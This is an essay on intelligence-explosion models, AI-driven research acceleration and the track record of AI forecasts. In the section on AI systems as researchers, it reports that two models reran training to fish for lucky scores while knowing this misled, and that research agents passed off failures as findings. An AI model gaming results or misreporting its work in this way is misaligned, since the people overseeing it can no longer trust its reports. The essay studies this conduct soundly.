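In Solomonoff's model, c is the effective size of the research community, counting people and machines, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the yearly spending on machines that do research. His first equation can stay as it was:

dc/dt = R × x

The second needs two more numbers, L and b:

dx/dt = A × c^L × x^(1 − b)

L measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Doubling the research community doubles the rate of progress if L is 1, but raises it by only 41% if L is 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for the same equipment.

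The other number, b, measures how fast discoveries get harder. If b is 0.5 and x has risen a hundredfold, a community of fixed size improves computers at a tenth of the original percentage rate. Solomonoff's own version has L = 1 and b = 0.

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

dx/dc = (A/R) × c^L × x^(−b)

We can multiply both sides by x^b and integrate from the start, when c and x are both 1:

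x^(1 + b) = 1 + (A/R) × (1 + b)/(L + 1) × (c^(L + 1) − 1)

When c is large, x and dc/dt are therefore both roughly proportional to c^((L + 1)/(1 + b)). c reaches infinity in a finite time only if this exponent is above 1, which means L must be greater than b. If L equals b, growth is exponential, and if L is less than b, it is slower than exponential.

For example, with L = 1 and b = 0.5, the power is 2/1.5, or 1.33, and c becomes infinite. With L = 0.5 and b = 1, the power is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and c stays finite forever. The table uses the budget and starting rate from Solomonoff's main example.

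| L and b | Years until c = 2 | Years until c = 10 | Years until c = 100 | Years until c is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1, b = 0 (Solomonoff) | 5.3 | 9.8 | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| L = 1, b = 0.5 | 5.7 | 14.1 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| L = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 5.9 | 17.5 | 33.5 | Never |
| L = 0.5, b = 1 | 6.2 | 22.3 | 58.8 | Never |

In every row, the community takes about six years to double for the first time. Someone watching only that doubling could hardly tell whether an infinity was approaching or the process would keep slowing down.

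Many recent writers consider a loop that needs no new hardware. Suppose x is the efficiency of AI software instead of the price of computing. Doubling that efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers, so c is proportional to x. Then dx/dt is proportional to x^(1 + L − b), and x again reaches infinity in finite time exactly when L is greater than b.

A runaway needs the ratio of L to b to be above 1, and we can estimate that ratio from history without knowing either number. If a technology improves at a steady percentage rate while its research community grows, the added researchers must be just offsetting the added difficulty. L/b is then the number of times the technology has doubled, divided by the number of times the research effort has doubled.

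### What growth economists found

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Thorstad used its finding that chip research rose eighteenfold to argue against Bostrom's model. An eighteenfold rise is about four doublings. Over the same period the number of components on a chip doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of research.

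For the US economy as a whole, they found that research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Their estimates imply a ratio of about one-third. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but chip designers gained far more from each increase in effort than the economy did. Whether an explosion is possible therefore depends on how much harder ideas get to find.

The figure for chips probably overstates the strength of the feedback loop, because it attributes all of the progress to research effort when chipmakers were also spending more and more on factories and equipment. If artificial researchers multiplied while the factories stayed the same, they would make less progress for the same effort.

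Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied this kind of obstacle in the 2017 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treated production and research as made up of many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. Output then depends on the tasks that still need people, however cheap the automated ones become.

If machines take over a tenth of the remaining human tasks every year and do them instantly, the human part of the work shrinks by 10% a year, so the whole job gets about 11% faster each year. This growth is exponential, and it continues only as long as engineers keep finding more tasks to automate. But in some economists' models, growth becomes infinite in finite time once machines can do every task, so the last few human tasks have an effect far out of proportion to their number.

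William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, looked for signs that such a transition was already under way. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, he reasoned that rapid progress in computing can transform the whole economy only if computers substitute well for other things. If they do, then well before the transition, productivity growth should speed up, a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital, and buyers should spend a growing share of their money on information goods as these get cheaper.

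Five of his seven tests came out against an approaching singularity. The other two were consistent with one, but the trends were so slow that it would still be about a century away. His data predate large neural networks, and all of his tests measure the economy as a whole. A feedback loop inside a few AI companies could advance far before it showed up in national statistics, so the tests are better evidence about the recent past than about that kind of explosion.

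### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's 1998 paper *Is a singularity just around the corner?* had taken the same approach to Vinge's claim. He started from the ordinary theory of investment, in which people fund projects until the return on the last one falls to the lowest they will accept. A major invention in one industry attracts money until its best uses run out, and the growth rate of the world economy hardly changes. To raise that rate quickly, a technology has to improve the worst project that investors would otherwise have funded, so it must be useful for almost everything.

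This is a strong objection to treating any impressive invention as the start of a singularity. It is weaker against machines that can do any kind of work, which Hanson analyzed separately the same year. He considered detailed computer emulations of human brains, which would let an owner turn computers directly into skilled labor. According to Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Hanson's equations lead to a world economy that doubles within months. The workers in this model are no smarter than people and don't design better minds. The growth comes from making more workers, faster than people can raise children.

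Hanson also extrapolated from history, describing world output as a series of exponential "modes", each much faster than the last. In the round figures he used later, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years under industry. Farming multiplied the growth rate by about 280 and industry by 60. Another jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson's 1998 prediction was somewhat slower, with a doubling time between a month and a year.

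This pattern rests on two jumps, too few to show that a third will come or how large it would be. Growth within each of Hanson's modes is exponential, so it never becomes infinite, unlike the hyperbola that von Foerster fitted to world population. Still, an economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as large after a year.

### One project or the whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence could make growth much faster. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts from November 2008 onward in which they argued about where that growth would happen. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, which both men called "foom". Hanson expected the gains to spread through the whole economy.

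Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computer tools to make better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. These became some of the most useful tools of the century, but they did not make the team radically productive. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few key ones from their inventors.

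Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was "insufficiently recursive". A mouse speeds up part of an engineer's work but doesn't improve the brain that does the inventing, whereas an AI that rewrote its own software would be improving the part that invents. This difference is real, but it doesn't show how many improvements such an AI would find. It also doesn't fully answer Hanson's point about small insights, because an AI working alone would have to come up with all of them itself.

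Hanson listed conditions that would let one competitor pull far ahead, and Yudkowsky accepted the list with additions. A competitor gains more if success depends on a few crucial design choices or if early wins help it win again, and less if rivals can copy its ideas or share its standards. Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, but that success was much less lopsided when farming and industry began. He thought this was mainly because information leaked much more easily by then, and he took it as a good sign for the future.

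In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tried to turn his side of the argument into a research problem. He called the unknown quantity the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and described three possible worlds.

- **Fizzle:** a machine that puts more work into improving itself gets only logarithmic returns. If its work is worth 1,000 units, the first round adds about 6.908 units. A second round, with that gain reinvested, raises the return only to 6.915.
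- **Combustion:** machines take over a growing share of the world's research, and economic growth speeds up gradually. He took this to be roughly Hanson's view.
- **Explosion:** one machine gets returns large enough, and soon enough, to leave everyone else behind.

He illustrated the importance of "soon enough" with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 others, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, as fission products broke down, and the pile could not sustain itself without them. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same factor on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, a new chip factory is like a delayed neutron, while a change to a program can take effect the same day, so two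 self-improvement loops with equal returns could run at very different speeds.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was human evolution. The evolution of *Homo erectus* into *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the evolution of earlier ancestors into *Homo erectus*. Improving intelligence therefore did not become steeply harder for evolution over that period, though it still might for engineers.

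### Estimates for software

Yudkowsky's fastest scenario depends mostly on software, because a machine can change its own programs without waiting for factories. Several researchers have since estimated the ratio L/b for software. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, found a ratio of about 0.8 for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose development is unusually well recorded. Their central estimates for some other kinds of software, including computer vision, were above 1, but the margins of error were wide.

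Forethought's 2025 analyses of a software-only explosion use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI as a whole, with a middle value of 1.2. The threshold of 1 is well inside this range, so we cannot determine from these data whether the condition holds.

A ratio of 1.2 would also mean a more gradual speed-up than the word "explosion" suggests. If L is 0.6 and b is 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency takes 7% less time than the one before. After ten doublings, when the software is about a thousand times as efficient, the pace has only doubled. If L is 0.4, a ratio of 0.8, each doubling takes 7% *more* time, and the pace has halved by the time the software reaches the same thousandfold gain. The difference between the two cases becomes large only in the long run.

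The suddenness in Forethought's forecast comes largely from the start of the process. When AI first replaces human researchers, companies might be able to run an enormous number of artificial researchers at once, which raises c before any feedback begins. Forethought estimated a chance of about 60% that this would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into one.

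The main objection is that AI research needs experiments, which need chips. Companies bought more chips as they hired more researchers, so the historical ratios include the benefit of both. In a software-only explosion the number of chips is fixed, and a million artificial researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. L would then be lower than the estimates imply. Forethought's researchers replied that better researchers could choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured them with chips held constant and AI doing all the research.

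Recent figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show how much software alone can contribute. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then usually train it further by rewarding good answers. Kaplan compared how well successive models predicted text with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

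IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives some of the numbers. Three Claude models were almost equally good at predicting text, but their scores on the index rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also predicted text nearly equally well, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either, but scored only 137. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer.

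Models can therefore improve a great deal without much larger training runs, as a software-only explosion requires. But Kaplan's figures cover only the final training runs, not the earlier experiments, so they don't show that researchers could have found those improvements without more chips. He still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

### AI systems as researchers

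All of these estimates concern a future in which AI does the research. Two groups tested in 2026 how close it was.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were given a problem already solved in a recent paper. That paper, which neither model had seen, introduced a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, no internet access and instructions to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing one.

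GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous count, but its method slowed training. The figure was 15% with equal training time and only the legitimate part of the method counted. Even that improvement seems to have come from older methods the model had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not help at all.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Their records show that they knew this would be misleading. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An artificial researcher that does this adds less to c than its output suggests, because a person has to check everything it reports.

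Newer models had learned about the original paper from their training data but still did not fully match its result, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. Owen and Bye noted that recent models scored far better than models from a year earlier would have.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used less narrowly defined problems. They gave the research question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent, a model that can run programs and use the web by itself. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments. The researchers who had written each paper then reviewed the agent's version as they would a submission to a leading conference.

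The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the failures as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and made no fundamental changes of direction afterward. When automated reviewers criticized a draft, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiment. They spent less than half of their model budget.

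The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Two papers are also a very small sample. But a second model, using different software, failed on one of the questions in nearly all the same ways, and the agents' own automated reviews never recommended acceptance.

AI does better when it can measure success automatically. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares research to an orchard where the low fruit is picked first. As an example, it uses a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In October 2024, people contributed a new training method, Muon, that cut the time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. More recently, contestants credited AI systems with helping on four improvements. In a related task, an AI method wrote chip-level code that ran more than 15% faster than the best human version.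 The experts who set that task said the AI used a strategy similar to the best human ones but carried it out better.

If AI mainly makes the easier discoveries, it can speed research up considerably for a while, but progress will slow as those run out. To sustain an explosion, it would also have to find new methods of its own. The bottleneck models of Aghion and his colleagues imply the same requirement, and Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* is a first attempt to check whether AI meets it. It divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Repeating the ratings could show whether AI is making progress on the hardest tasks or only on the easy ones.

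### How much faster research has become

AI can speed up research long before it can do research alone, and companies have reported large gains. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that a typical engineer was contributing eight times as much code as before. The company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that the speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

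Speeding up parts of a job does not necessarily make the whole job much faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined Anthropic's apparent acceptance that AI had made its staff four times as productive. Taken literally, this would mean that AI helped the company as much as having every technical employee work, think and hold meetings four times as fast without AI. The writer thought that very unlikely.

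Controlled trials would be more convincing, but they have become difficult. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in a 2025 trial that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), later tools seem to speed programmers up, but the trial's method no longer gives reliable results.

The most detailed evidence on the whole self-improvement loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training computation did not explain the change.

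According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it called the figure uncertain. METR also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own. People were still doing the research with a great deal of help from AI, which is a partial version of Good's loop.

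The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. If 80% of the acceleration came from AI, then AI alone raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times what it had been. L would have to be about 0.2 for a twelvefold rise in effective research effort to have only that effect.

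The true value of L is probably higher. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and employees had used the best model for only part of the year. If L is that low, waiting for experiments is a likely reason. An explosion would still be possible if b were even lower.

The estimate of the acceleration is open to question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence, since METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the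 conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

In the 2008 debate, Hanson expected leaks to keep competitors close together, but the company made these redactions to prevent a leak. If an AI company can keep the methods behind its acceleration secret, one of Hanson's main reasons for expecting a shared takeoff becomes weaker.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests like these exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He used data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own employees' use of AI. Forecasters often measure progress by how long the tasks that AI can complete would take a person. On real work at OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. Tests tend to use tasks with clear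 right answers, which are less common in real research. However, Naam used little data from Anthropic, so his figures don't directly contradict METR's.

The tests are also becoming too easy. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved.

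Progress can also accelerate without feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves by how well each predicted results not used to fit it. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but the cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. One such invention can raise the rate of progress once without making the next invention come sooner.

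METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year, but said its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work and that it was not confident in the latest one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi went further, writing that a naive extrapolation put full self-improvement less than a year away. The table at the start of this section shows why that is hard to infer from one year of data. The pace of progress could double in a loop with L above b, or in one with L below b that has recently gained many assistants. The two cases would differ in how long the next doubling takes, and in whether it happens at all without more chips or staff.

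## How the predicted dates have turned out

As of December 2026, nobody has built a machine that can do almost everything a human mind can do, and no series of machines designing better machines has surpassed human intelligence. Most of the forecasts made before 1980 have therefore failed. Several later forecasts are for dates between 2029 and 2050 and cannot be judged yet.

### The scorecard

This table covers forecasts that machines would match people, in general or at one task, or that computers would match the brain's estimated power.

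| Author | Made | Event predicted | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Failed; a computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Failed; clearly true by 2026 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer writes music that critics value | 1967 | Too vague to judge |
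| Simon | 1960 or 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 or 1985 | Failed, and still not true |
| Minsky | 1961 | Machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence | Within his lifetime; he died in 2016 | Too vague to judge, because of "may" |
| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Failed |
| Minsky, who denied it | 1970 | A machine has average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Failed |
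| Moravec | 1978 | "Truly smart machines" | 2010 | Failed |
| Moravec | 1988 | A $10 million computer matches his estimate of the brain | 2010 | Met |
| Moravec | 1998 | A $1,000 computer matches his higher estimate | 2020s | Roughly met, depending on how one counts operations |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second | 2020 | Failed |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
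| Moravec | 1999 | Robots become real rivals to human intelligence | 2050 | Open |

The next table covers forecasts of superhuman machines or runaway progress.

| Author | Made | Event predicted | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 | A machine designs better ones, and science develops explosively | 1978 | Failed |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Failed |
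| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take 10 years | Failed |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | Machines make the research community a hundred times as large, just before the infinity point | About 2036 | Open |
| Vinge | 1993 | People have the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Failed on a plain reading |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open; partly met in mathematics |
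| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open, but loosely defined |

Some of these judgments are debatable. A defender of Vinge could argue that the means existed in 2023, because companies had large neural networks and the chips to train them. But nobody knew how to turn these into a superhuman mind, and Vinge meant more than hardware.

Whether Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 comes true will depend on the rules of the Turing test, because fooling an ordinary person for five minutes is much easier than fooling an expert for hours. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) nevertheless uses the forecast as an example of a prediction that anyone can check as it stands.

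His hardware forecast failed, although AI has advanced quickly. He had expected software to progress more slowly than hardware.

### What AI can do in late 2026

AI has made its most dramatic progress in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in the subject. He developed the proof with an internal version of Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib organizations certified it the next day.

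Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the six months before that. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, which, like the Riemann hypothesis, carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. In October, it released 706 significant results at once.

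People still contributed to the Riemann proof. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge says he had wanted to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and guided the work to the right setting for them. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

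This is a small example of the kind of progress Vinge predicted, which people cannot follow. But they can still be confident that the result is true. According to *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* in the Hindustan Times, programmers have written Lean's checker separately in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the argument a great deal, so people may understand it before long.

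AI has improved steadily at software too. METR measures how long a programming task would take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives some of the results:

| Model | Released | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
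| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks and few harder ones were left to test it on. In May 2026 the figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was 16 hours, or two working days. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that succeeding half the time is a low standard and that the tasks involve only software. When METR required success 80% of the time, Mythos's figure fell from 16 hours to about three, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

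Models can also operate ordinary computer programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this ability, at about 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model scored 65.7% and took nearly twice as long. Robots are improving as well. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's report that robots controlled by Claude Fable 5.2 solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap, and that the model did better than most specialized systems at controlling a simulated two-armed robot.

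The main weakness is in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that led its index of general capability. Lee suggests that tests can give a different impression because tasks at work, unlike test tasks, often depend on other people, change along the way, and end in disagreement about whether they were done well.

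### Which forecasts this supports

Of the forecasts, Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 and Kurzweil's date of 2029 have gained the most plausibility since ten years ago, when no program could hold a sensible conversation on an arbitrary subject. Programs still fall short mostly in reliability and open-ended work, and that gap could close in three or four years or take much longer.

Simon and Newell were right that computers would prove important theorems, but the proofs of 2026 came 59 years after their deadline. Simon's claim about "any work" also includes physical labor, where machines remain further behind.

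Moravec predicted that robots would develop reasoning last, and that order has not held up well. Programs without bodies have proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, while robots are still learning to handle household objects.

Good's view of intelligence has a similar problem. He imagined a single scale running from a lizard to a baby to Newton, with an ordinary person well below the top. A system that outperforms the best mathematicians but can't do an ordinary job well enough for an employer has no clear place on that scale. This does not necessarily make an intelligence explosion less likely. If designing better AI resembles mathematics more than office work, machines could take over that design work before they reach human level in general.

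Sources disagree about whether AI's mathematical ability will carry over to improving AI. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which would include improving AI. Understanding AI says the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, but judging a new training method may take weeks of experiments.

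The evidence for an intelligence explosion is much weaker than the evidence for human-level AI. Even at Anthropic, where AI has sped up progress, human researchers still control the process. However, The Indian Express reports that METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

In Solomonoff's main example, which starts in 2025, machines would by now have increased the effective size of the computer science community by a little less than a quarter. The speed-up at Anthropic is at least that large, but it is one company's progress, mostly in software, while his equations describe the whole field and the price of hardware. Under his equations, the machines' contribution also would not match the human community's until around 2030, so it is too early for a strict test of his forecast.

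### Patterns in past forecasts

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala did the best-known study of how AI predictions have turned out. They drew on 257 predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers at the Singularity Institute, had collected from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group. If someone predicted only a partial or a superintelligent AI, he used that date without adjustment. A poll such as Michie's, which had 67 respondents, therefore counts as one prediction.

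AI Impacts (2015) coded the same statements differently. Where possible, it recorded two dates for each: the latest by which the person thought human-level AI unlikely, and the earliest by which they thought it likely. It did this because someone who denies that human-level AI will exist in 2050 may expect it in 2060 or never. Armstrong welcomed this second interpretation of the statements.

The forecasts often differed by fifty years, but many put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. This was true of 21 of the 62 forecasts by experts and 13 of the 33 by non-experts. Fifteen forecasts had already failed, and their waiting times followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had shown no special skill at predicting the date.

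The comparison with failed forecasts is weaker criticism than it seems, because a forecast made in 2010 for 2030 could not have failed by 2012, however bad it was, and could still come true. Someone who always expects human-level AI in twenty years will be wrong for decades and then right once. The cluster of forecasts around twenty years ahead is good evidence that many forecasters weren't responding to progress, since the expected wait should shrink as the date approaches.

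Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular explanation for these dates, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, had named this the Maes-Garreau law, and *IEEE Spectrum* made a similar accusation in 2008. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12, or 22%, gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the surrounding sixty years, about 17% would have fallen in that window.

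AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* supports this result. The correlation between forecasters' age and their predicted wait for AI was −0.017, practically zero. If forecasters generally predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, older ones would have predicted much shorter waits than younger ones. Some individuals may still have chosen hopeful dates.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results because forecasters of AI get almost no feedback and cannot practice on similar cases. They also distinguished work that needs mostly effort from work that needs new ideas, such as solving the Riemann hypothesis. Engineers can often estimate how long the first kind will take, but nobody knows how to predict when a new idea will come.

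Yudkowsky noted that a week before the AI-assisted proof appeared, forecasters still expected one in 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that one might come in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other questions, about the chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and they gave it 10%. People were too pessimistic because of missing insights, the same reason the early AI researchers had been too optimistic.

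### How general the early hype was

In a 2016 review, Muehlhauser examined whether researchers had been as overconfident as people suppose. He read several histories of the field and tracked down many of the original forecasts to see them in context. He concluded that optimism peaked from 1956 to 1973, but that later writers commonly exaggerated the best-known examples, including Simon's remark about "any work" and the disputed *Life* quotation. The boom of the early 1980s seemed to him mostly about commercial expert systems.

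Some well-known researchers were much more cautious. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own until 1980. He expected people and computers to work closely together for about 15 years before then, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". In 1977 McCarthy thought AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and guessed that it would take 5 to 500 years.

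The vast majority of early publications gave no forecast. Muehlhauser thought it possible that most researchers were more skeptical than Simon and Minsky but had less reason to write about it. Researchers who agreed with Simon and Minsky might also have written nothing, so Michie's 1972 poll is better evidence of skepticism. Most of its respondents expected a wait of more than twenty years.

### Surveys of AI researchers

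Large surveys became common in the 2010s. The table gives the median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of human-level AI, except in 1972, when Michie offered only broad ranges.

| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Between 1992 and 2022 | 20 to 50 |
| 2012–13 | Four groups, most of them AI researchers | 2040 | About 27 |
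| 2016 | Machine-learning researchers | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 296 machine-learning researchers | 2060 | About 40 |
| 2022 | Machine-learning researchers | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | Experts on AI, including economists and policy researchers | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 24 |

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports the survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012–13. The median answer was 2040 but the mean was 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raised the mean. People at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave a median of 2040, while members of a Greek AI association gave 2050, so some of the later move to 2061 may reflect who answered. The 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), drew on researchers who had presented at two leading conferences,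 much like the 2016 survey, and the two surveys' medians were almost the same.

The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when the median moved 13 years earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that these answers depend heavily on wording. In 2023 the organizers asked some respondents when machines could do every *occupation* instead of every task, and the median was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

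The newest large survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026, used a demanding definition that required an AI system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The typical expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance that it does not happen this century moves the date by which experts gave it a 50% chance to roughly the late 2050s.

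These answers came before the mathematical results of the autumn, and one related forecast became outdated almost immediately. When the survey opened, the best model could complete 90-minute software tasks 80% of the time. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, but METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos on May 8, before the survey closed.

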